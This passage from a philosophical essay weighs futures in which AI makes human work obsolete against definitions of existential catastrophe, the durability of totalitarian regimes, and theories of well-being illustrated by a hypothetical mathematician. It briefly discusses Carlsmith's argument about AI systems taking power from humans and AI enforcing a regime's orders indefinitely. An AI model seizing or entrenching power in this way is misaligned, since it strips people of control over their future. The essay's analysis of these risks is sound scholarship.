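B is the hardest to judge. Rulers might abolish disease and make life better for everyone for a million years, but never let anyone else decide anything important. On Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, this might fulfil much of humanity's potential, but someone who thinks self-government is a large part of a good future would say it fulfils little.

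It also matters who the rulers are. Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that take power from practically all humans without anyone intending it. A billionaire who used obedient AI systems to rule everyone else would fall outside that argument, though the result could still meet Carlsmith's definition of a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how widely people must share influence for humanity to count as having it. If a thousand people still decided everything, humanity would have kept control in one sense, but the other eight billion people would have no influence.

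People might also choose B. Carlsmith accepts that sharing power with AI systems may eventually be right, provided people choose it knowingly. A vote to hand over power would meet that condition better than a gradual loss of control. But if later generations couldn't reverse the vote, they would have no more influence than if their ancestors had lost a war.

C does not meet most of the definitions because losing a job does not remove a person's vote or close off any future. A free society could spend a century on gardening and then take up something more ambitious. But people would have to remain able to change course. If hardly anyone learned enough to tell when the machines' advice was bad, elections would continue but voters would have little idea what they were choosing, and C would turn into B.

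Turchin and Denkenberger suggest another way C could go wrong. They first set unemployment aside but later compare workers whose labour loses its value to a species that loses its ecological niche. People who feel useless and live on a basic income might turn to addictive drugs or AI-made entertainment, have few children and become something like an endangered species in about a century.

That seems too fast. If women had one child each on average, every generation would be about half the size of the one before. A population of eight billion would still be roughly 800 million after 100 years, and about eight million after 300. Low birth rates could matter over several centuries, but people would have a long time to notice. The evidence from cash payments also gives little support to the idea that a secure income leads people to withdraw from life, although the recipients still had jobs they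 could go back to.

### Two hundred years or for good

Almost every "yes" in the table no longer applies if the outcome eventually ends and people recover. If A lasts for 200 years, the population stays at eight billion and people live to 80, about 20 billion people will be born into it, more than twice as many as are alive now. If humanity then recovers fully, A still does not meet Bostrom's or Ord's definition.

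The reason is the assumed length of humanity's future. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years. If humanity lasts that long, 200 years is 0.02% of its future, and a regime that permanently destroys nine tenths of the future's value is 4,500 times as bad as one that destroys all value for 200 years. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the permanent regime is then 4.5 times as bad, in expectation, as the certainty of the temporary one.

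The comparison changes if humanity has only another 1,000 years, because a 200-year loss is then a fifth of its future. The ranking therefore depends on how long people or their successors will last, and nobody has good evidence for that. It also assumes that value in the distant future counts as much as value now.

A temporary loss can also have permanent effects. Over two centuries, rulers who don't care about everyone else could start a nuclear war or lose control of a dangerous technology. Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. Even a temporary A would probably qualify, and so might B. Critch and Krueger similarly listed economic displacement among the conditions that could lead to disaster.

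It is much harder to show that a loss is permanent than to show that it is severe. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society that has not recovered by a given date may still recover later, and that a low estimated chance of recovery does not mean recovery is impossible. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain what would rule out every means of recovery.

Suppose a regime has the same chance $h$ of ending each year. The chance that it lasts $T$ years is

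$$(1-h)^T$$

A regime with a 1% chance of ending each year lasts 100 years on average and has about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 1,000. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the regime has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years but practically none of lasting 100,000. To last for a large part of a million-year future, a regime would have to reduce its yearly chance of ending almost to zero.

This is a good reason for scepticism about lock-in, but the end of a regime does not always bring recovery. One tyranny can replace another, as often happens already. A regime might also leave people dependent on machines they can no longer understand, so that they starve when it falls.

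### How totalitarian regimes end

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote a chapter on how long totalitarian governments could last, for a book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited. He described the chapter's argument in Econlib's *What the Future Holds* (2005) while he was still writing it. Nazi Germany had lasted less than thirteen years when it lost the Second World War. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese live fairly normal lives and began to move towards a market economy.

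One of the three regimes lost a war, and the other two softened under new leaders. Caplan thinks that how long such regimes last depends mainly on succession. A totalitarian state with free neighbours, he argues, has to let its future leaders learn from the outside world or it falls dangerously far behind, but what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, recalled that trips to western Europe in the 1970s had made him wonder why people there lived better.

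Caplan concludes that the great technological danger is anything that helps to solve the problem of succession, and that the great political danger is movement towards world government, because a world state would have no free neighbours. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), he gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, though he admits that this is guesswork.

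Mass obsolescence might close several of these exits at once. Repression usually makes a country poorer, because frightened people hide bad news and talented people leave. If machines do the work and the inventing, a ruler can repress people without the country falling behind. A future Gorbachev could travel abroad and find the free countries no richer than his own. The ruler would also have less to fear from strikes, or from soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd.

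Succession might become easier too. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that AI systems don't die, so a regime could use them to keep itself unchanged for millennia. A founder who didn't trust his children could leave an AI system that followed his instructions in control of the police and the army.

Caplan's account of why these regimes were so brutal makes A look less likely and B more likely. According to the opening of his published chapter, *The totalitarian threat*, such governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but needed only a small part of that brutality to stay in power. Its main purpose was to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. A ruler with good machines doesn't need willing servants, so he may have little reason to terrorise anyone who keeps quiet. His subjects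 would be much better off, but they would also have less reason to risk their lives to overthrow him.

Turchin and Denkenberger think a worldwide surveillance state would be fragile and could collapse completely, as very complex societies often do. If they are right, the loss of freedom would not last, though people who depended on the system for food might not survive its collapse.

A machine that enforces a dead founder's wishes would also encounter situations the founder never imagined. If people have to interpret its instructions and repair it, they may change its orders. If the machine interprets the instructions itself, it may slowly stop doing what the founder wanted. Neither possibility guarantees that ordinary people would regain their influence, but both make it harder to keep a regime unchanged for a million years.

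Finally, several powerful states will probably continue to exist, and they need not all develop in the same way. A country where people still govern themselves could shelter refugees and show that another way of life is possible. This is Caplan's case against world government. But *The Intelligence Curse* warns that competition would punish the generous country. Rival states could therefore either preserve an alternative or push every country towards the same outcome.

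Past experience doesn't settle how strong these replies are. Most totalitarian regimes have ended within a lifetime, but North Korea's has lasted since 1948 and survived two successions, even as South Korea became far richer. All of these governments have depended on their people's work.

### Does the framework rank oppression too low?

Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object to Bostrom's threshold in *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory* (2021). Genocide, the world wars and the enslavement of much of the world fall below that threshold. Apartheid would too, since it ended. They quote Bostrom's remark that, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst past catastrophes are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

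They argue that a genocide does cause a permanent loss, because it ends one way of being human. They also cite Kyle Powys Whyte, a Potawatomi scholar, who writes that Indigenous peoples have already experienced much of what others fear from climate change, including ecosystem collapse and forced relocation. Calling such dangers unprecedented overlooks the people who have survived them.

Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be extremely horrible even though humanity could eventually recover, and that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable. He also recognised that such a regime could be terminal for the groups it persecuted, and gave genocide and permanent enslavement as examples of terminal harm. On this view, "existential" describes how much of humanity's future is lost, so something can be a moral disaster without being existential.

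Schuster and Woods also go too far when they say that an event could qualify as an existential catastrophe only after everyone was gone. A lasting version of A would qualify even if billions of people were still alive.

Bostrom's reply is a good defence of the definition but a weaker defence of how people use it. Calling only some disasters existential will influence what governments and donors pay to prevent. If they spent their money only on existential risks, their only reason to prevent 200 years of oppression, which 20 billion people would live through, would be that it might lead to something permanent. The book with Caplan's chapter defines a broader term, global catastrophic risk, as a risk that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale, and A would meet that definition within a few years.

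In practice the two concerns often support the same actions. Nobody in the first decade of A could know whether it would last 200 years or forever, and preserving people's ability to remove their rulers would help in either case. The concerns conflict more over B and C. Someone worried about present suffering may consider a comfortable life without influence a success, while someone worried about the long-run future may see it as the end of most of what mattered.

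Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* that defining existential risk by the value it destroys makes the whole field depend on one group's values. Permanent stagnation, for example, is a catastrophe for Bostrom because he thinks technological maturity would make enormously good futures possible. A person who wants people to go on living roughly as they do now, in peace and with enough to eat, may not think anything has been lost. Definitions that count deaths avoid most of this disagreement, but A, in which most people live under permanent oppression, would not be a catastrophe under them if enough people stayed alive.

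## Whether unused ability is a loss when people live well

In outcome C, people are free and comfortable, but hardly anyone needs their work. Ruth, a hypothetical girl who grows up there, has a rare gift for mathematics. She gives it up at fifteen because machines prove every interesting theorem before a person can. She spends her life gardening, dancing and seeing friends, and she is content. Whether she has lost anything depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which philosophers call well-being.

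The answer also depends on which life we compare Ruth's with. If she had been born today, she might have become a professor, or she might have been a lost Einstein who never met a mathematician. She could easily be worse off in C than as the professor, but better off than as the lost Einstein. We can also compare her with a Ruth who lived in C and kept studying anyway.

### Pleasure and satisfied desires

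Hedonists believe that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. On this view Ruth has lost nothing if she enjoys gardening as much as she would have enjoyed research. She may even be better off, since mathematicians spend a lot of their time stuck on problems. Many other people would gain more clearly, because C frees them from dull or exhausting jobs without making them poor.

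Hedonism can make very limited lives look excellent, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* imagines a soul choosing between eighty years as a human being and a much longer life as an oyster that feels only faint pleasure. If a human year contains 100 units of pleasure and an oyster year a tenth of a unit, the oyster's life is better by hedonism's measure once it lasts more than 80,000 years. Many people would still choose the human life. John Stuart Mill argued that some pleasures are better in quality, and that people who have known both kinds should be the judges. Ruth stopped too early to know what research is like, so by Mill's test she isn't qualified to judge that gardening is as good.

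Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known objection. The machine would give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel, and you wouldn't know you were plugged in. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake, because we want to do things and not just feel as if we had. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure when they care about novels and friends for their own sake, so we would have this intuition even if only pleasure mattered. C might well have such machines, but Ruth's garden and friends are real, so the objection doesn't apply to her life.

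Other philosophers think people's lives go well when they get what they want. Ruth wants a garden and friends, and she has them. But people can want things out of ignorance. The encyclopedia describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He could become a cook or a gardener instead, but he stays because he has no idea what those lives are like. Many desire theorists therefore count only what people would want if they knew the facts. Ruth might have wanted to be a mathematician if she had known what it was like. Even then, on the encyclopedia's reading, giving her mathematics would benefit her only if she actually came to want it.

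John Rawls's example of the grass-counter is even closer to Ruth's case. A brilliant Harvard mathematician knows all her options and wants most to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. A desire theorist has to accept that this is the best life for her, unless she is ill or misinformed. People who can't believe this have a reason to reject the theory, but they needn't doubt that Ruth's life is best for her, since it contains friendship and skill.

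C does frustrate many mathematicians' desire to be the first to prove something. On a desire theory, this is a loss for someone like Hugo Duminil-Copin, who has that desire, but not for a child who never forms it.

### Knowledge and achievement

A third group of philosophers thinks some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. One of them, Thomas Hurka, lists pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue and friendship, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Best Things in Life*. Ruth has pleasure and friendship, and nothing stops her from being virtuous, but she is short of knowledge and achievement.

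In a lecture at Oxford, Hurka (2024) explained why some knowledge is worth more than other knowledge. Knowing the number of blades of grass in a lawn has hardly any value. Knowing a law of physics is worth much more because the law covers more of the world, and more still if you have used it to explain other things. Similarly, achieving a goal is worth more if the goal involves more people, places and times, and if reaching it means reaching many smaller goals along the way.

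On this account, a theorem is just as worth knowing after a machine has proved it, and Ruth would still reach forty smaller goals if she worked out her own proof in forty steps. She would lose something, because her proof would no longer help other mathematicians, as a new one might have done for centuries. But according to a summary of his lectures by Moore (2024), Hurka suggested that the structure of smaller goals may matter more than the reach of the final one. If so, doing mathematics keeps most of its value in C, and Ruth has missed that value mainly because she stopped.

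Gwen Bradford, another philosopher, thinks achievements are valuable because they take effort. On her view, Ruth might lose even less by giving up mathematics, as long as she found something else as hard. Dancing could be enough if she worked at it.

Perfectionists hold that a good human life consists in excellence. Some of them, including Hurka in *Perfectionism* (1993), tie excellence to developing human nature, especially reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) points out that a person with extraordinary potential who stops at a decent level does badly by this standard, because she could have done much more. Other perfectionists list the things that make a life excellent, and they can more easily accept that a fair amount of friendship, knowledge and art is enough. The first group would judge Ruth's life a serious waste,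 but the second could count it as a success.

One could say instead that only using one's abilities matters, whatever the result. C would then be fairly harmless for anyone who kept using their abilities, but a failed proof would be as good as a sound one. Von Kriegstein (2024) similarly objects that one form of perfectionism can't account for knowledge and achievement, because both require success.

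### What Ruth was able to do

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, a way of assessing people's lives by what they are able to do and be as well as what they actually do. Sen's standard example compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Both eat equally little, but only the one fasting could have eaten more.

On this approach we need to know more about Ruth's school. If she had good teachers and could have gone on to study with other mathematicians, she had the capability and chose not to use it. If her school had dropped advanced mathematics because no employer wanted it, she lost something important, even if she would have ended up gardening anyway.

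Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities includes an education that develops thought and imagination, political participation, the right to seek employment on equal terms, and the ability to work in relationships of mutual recognition with other workers. People in C would have the first two but could make little use of the third. Nussbaum could therefore count C as a loss for nearly everyone, though a society might replace part of what is missing with clubs, choirs or local politics.

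When people freely choose to give up a skill, they can also deprive others of the chance to develop it. Suppose one person in a thousand keeps up advanced mathematics. A town of 20,000 then has about twenty such people, enough for a lively seminar. If the share drops to one in 100,000, most towns that size have nobody. A machine could still teach a curious child there, but she would have no one to follow or compete with, and children seem to become inventors partly by copying the adults around them.

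### Leisure and games

John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that within a hundred years people in rich countries would need to work only about fifteen hours a week, and that their real problem would be how to live "wisely, agreeably, and well". Bertrand Russell's 1932 essay *In Praise of Idleness* proposed a four-hour day. He thought workers chose passive amusements because their jobs left them too tired for anything else. With more leisure, he argued, anyone curious about science could pursue it, and he guessed that at least one person in a hundred would use the time to do something of public importance.

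Skidelsky defends their view in *Economic Possibilities for Ourselves*. He argues that most people wrongly assume work has always been the main source of meaning, and he cites surveys in which people in most developed countries say they would prefer shorter hours. He also thinks education can help people use their leisure well. But in the futures Keynes and Russell imagined, people worked less and others still needed their work, so neither was describing C. Keynes himself feared that people might have something like a nervous breakdown when they no longer had to struggle for a living.

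In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits imagined a Utopia where machines supply everything and no work is necessary. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but she accepts rules that make getting it there much harder. The Grasshopper of the title argues that people in Utopia would have nothing left to do but play games. One inhabitant wants to do science although computers already hold all the answers, so he refuses to look them up, just as people doing a crossword refuse to look up the solution.

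Ruth could do mathematics in the same way. Success at a serious game is hard, and an essay on Suits in the New Statesman (2019) treats it as one example of the general good of achievement. In *Games and the Good*, Hurka and John Tasioulas disagree about why games are valuable. Hurka stresses the achievement, which lies entirely in the process because the goal is trivial. Tasioulas thinks play comes first. If he is right, people with no talent could get much of the benefit, which matters because few people have Ruth's ability. Mathematics also has an advantage over golf, since a person who succeeds at it learns something worth knowing.

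Suits himself had a doubt at the end of *The Grasshopper*, where the title character fears that most people would not find life worth living unless they believed they were doing something useful.

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher defines obsolescence as no longer being useful or used. He welcomes it at work because he thinks most jobs give people too little freedom and too many bosses. He is more worried about it outside work, and in his outline of the book he warns that machines may distract and manipulate us, and may turn us into "moral patients" who receive benefits but change nothing.

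Danaher considers two ways out. One is for people to become cyborgs, which Vector's *Automation and Utopia*, a review of the book, explains would keep them economically valuable. The other is for people to spend their lives in games and virtual worlds. Danaher defends both but discusses the limits of the cyborg option at length. He also argues that much of what we call virtual is real. This helps to answer Nozick, because a woman who wins an online chess tournament really has beaten her opponents, while a person in the experience machine only thinks she has written a novel. It does less to address Danaher's worry about moral patients, because a chess champion is active but nobody else's life depends on whether she wins.

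### When hardly anything needs doing

C is a world of what Nick Bostrom calls shallow redundancy, in which machines do the jobs but people still have to exercise to get fit and study to learn. *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) focuses more on a "post-instrumental" condition, in which no human effort serves any practical purpose. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) illustrates this deep redundancy with tiny robots that could keep people fit while they slept and machines that could edit new knowledge directly into their brains.

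Bostrom regards shallow redundancy as a fairly superficial problem, which a culture of hobbies, arts, sport and conversation could solve. Deep redundancy would change Ruth's situation much more. She could wake up one morning knowing all of mathematics, but learning it would no longer be an achievement.

He is still optimistic. Life could be full of intense pleasure and beauty, and machines could set people challenges to give them what he calls artificial purpose. Some philosophers think a meaningful life requires producing something of value, and he accepts that people would no longer do so. But they could still love and appreciate what is good, and he asks why that wouldn't be enough.

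Hammerton complains that Bostrom never works out how to weigh these goods against each other. Hurka (2019) raises the same difficulty for any theory with several goods on its list, asking whether enough pleasure could make up for having no knowledge or achievement. An example with invented scores shows how much depends on the answer:

| | Pleasure | Knowledge | Achievement | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
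| A good life today | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Deep redundancy | 20 | 4 | 0 | 24 | 0 |

Deep redundancy is far better than today if goods simply add up, but worth nothing if each good is worthless without the others. Neither extreme is very plausible, since great pleasure is surely worth something on its own. Any view in between requires a judgement that Bostrom doesn't make.

*Introducing the concept of ikigai to the ethics of AI*, by Ziesche and Yampolskiy, describes the danger in terms of *ikigai*, a Japanese word for a reason to live. It coined the term "i-risk" for scenarios in which people can no longer pursue their *ikigai*. Having one also seems to matter for health. Toshimasa Sone and colleagues followed about 43,000 Japanese adults for seven years and reported in 2008 that those who said they had no *ikigai* were about 50% more likely to die in that time. The researchers tried to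 adjust for other differences between the groups, but people without *ikigai* were also more often ill or unemployed, so it is hard to know how much the lack of purpose contributed. An *ikigai* can be a grandchild or a garden as well as a job.

Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, doubts that people could simply switch from one source of meaning to another. He grants that hobbies, family and civic life can be at least as meaningful as work, but people build their identities and projects over many years. A trucker who sees life on the road as part of who he is may be unable to care much about painting, however worthwhile it is. Scripter adds that losing a job hurts more in a society that judges people by their work, and that a fast change makes it harder to adapt. He compares the loss to grief, which money doesn't cure.

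This argument is convincing for people who have already built their lives around a job, and it fits Marienthal, where the men found little to do with their plentiful free time. But Scripter deliberately limits it to a period of transition in which many others still work. It applies to a mathematician who is fifty when the machines arrive, and much less to Ruth, who never became a mathematician. Generations who had never known paid work might have nothing to grieve for.

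### Contentment and adaptation

Ruth's contentment might only show that she has got used to having less. Jon Elster named this problem after the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Sen gave the example of a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Widows there were generally worse off than widowers. Yet nearly half of the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, while hardly any of the widows did, apparently because they had learned to expect very little.

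Theories based on pleasure or desire have trouble with such cases, because a person who has adapted may really feel fine and get what she wants. Ruth differs from the widows because nobody has starved or mistreated her. But she stopped wanting to be a mathematician when she saw that machines would always be first, much as the fox stopped wanting the grapes.

Michael Cholbi, whom Scripter cites, argues that the desire for work is itself an adaptive preference. People who must work to live have a strong reason to learn to want it. The economist Daniel Susskind compares work to a drug that stops us from looking for meaning elsewhere. If they are right, a person from our world who pitied Ruth would be a little like the monk, unable to imagine life outside the monastery.

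One way to tell adaptation from real preference is to ask whether a person would make the same choice after trying the alternative, with nobody punishing her either way. If Ruth still preferred the garden after a few years of good mathematics teaching, there would be little reason to think she was deceiving herself.

Critics say that this view is élitist and leads to paternalism, because it lets experts overrule happy people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that accepting a theory of well-being doesn't by itself commit anyone to interfering. One can believe that Ruth is missing something and that she has every right to go without it. The list of goods can also include running one's own life, in which case forcing her to study would do her some harm. According to Moore, Hurka defends only gentle measures, such as subsidies for the arts and a broad education for everyone.

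The question is harder for children. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents in Wisconsin to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. The Amish could point out that their young people grew up hard-working and able to support themselves. Justice William O. Douglas, who dissented in part, objected that nobody had asked most of the children, and that one of them might want to be a pianist or an astronaut. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults shouldn't close off options before a child is old enough to choose. At ten, Ruth has no settled view of how to live, so making her learn mathematics wouldn't overrule one. Making her learn it as an adult would be much harder to justify.

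### How large the loss is

The table compares C with life today, which means a successful career in mathematics for Ruth and an ordinary job for most people.

| View of what is good | Ruth | Most people |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | No loss if she enjoys her life as much | Probably a gain, because they have less drudgery and worry |
| Satisfied desires | A loss only if she wants to discover something new | A gain, unless they want others to need them |
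| A list of objective goods | A moderate loss of knowledge and achievement | A gain if they use the time to learn or make things |
| Developing human nature | A large loss, because her potential was so great | Depends on whether their jobs developed their abilities |
| Capabilities | A loss if good teaching or colleagues weren't available | More free time, but no chance to earn a living by working |

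The total also depends on how much weight the greatest achievements get. Nietzsche is famous for the extreme view that only the excellence of people like Goethe counts, which would make C a disaster if it stopped such people from appearing. Derek Parfit suggested that a change that removed one of the best things in life might be for the worse even if it greatly benefited people overall. Human mathematical discovery could be one of those things. But Parfit conceded that it is hard to believe the very best things are infinitely better than things that are almost as good.

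A milder view gives great achievements some extra weight. Suppose one person in a hundred is as gifted as Ruth and achieves 100 today, while the other 99 achieve 10 each. In C, the gifted person drops to 10, but the others use their free time to reach 12. If we simply add up the achievements, the total rises from 1,090 today to 1,198 in C, a gain of 10%. If we square each achievement first, so that one twice as great counts four times as much, the total falls from 19,900 to 14,356, a loss of 28%.

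This assumes that every gifted person gets a chance today, which is far from true. If only one in four does and the other gifted people achieve 10, today's total with squares is 12,475, and C is a 15% gain. But if the other 99 people stay at 10 in C, it becomes a loss of about 2% with simple addition and 20% with squares. The OpenResearch trial gives some reason to expect them to stay at 10, since recipients used most of their extra time for leisure.
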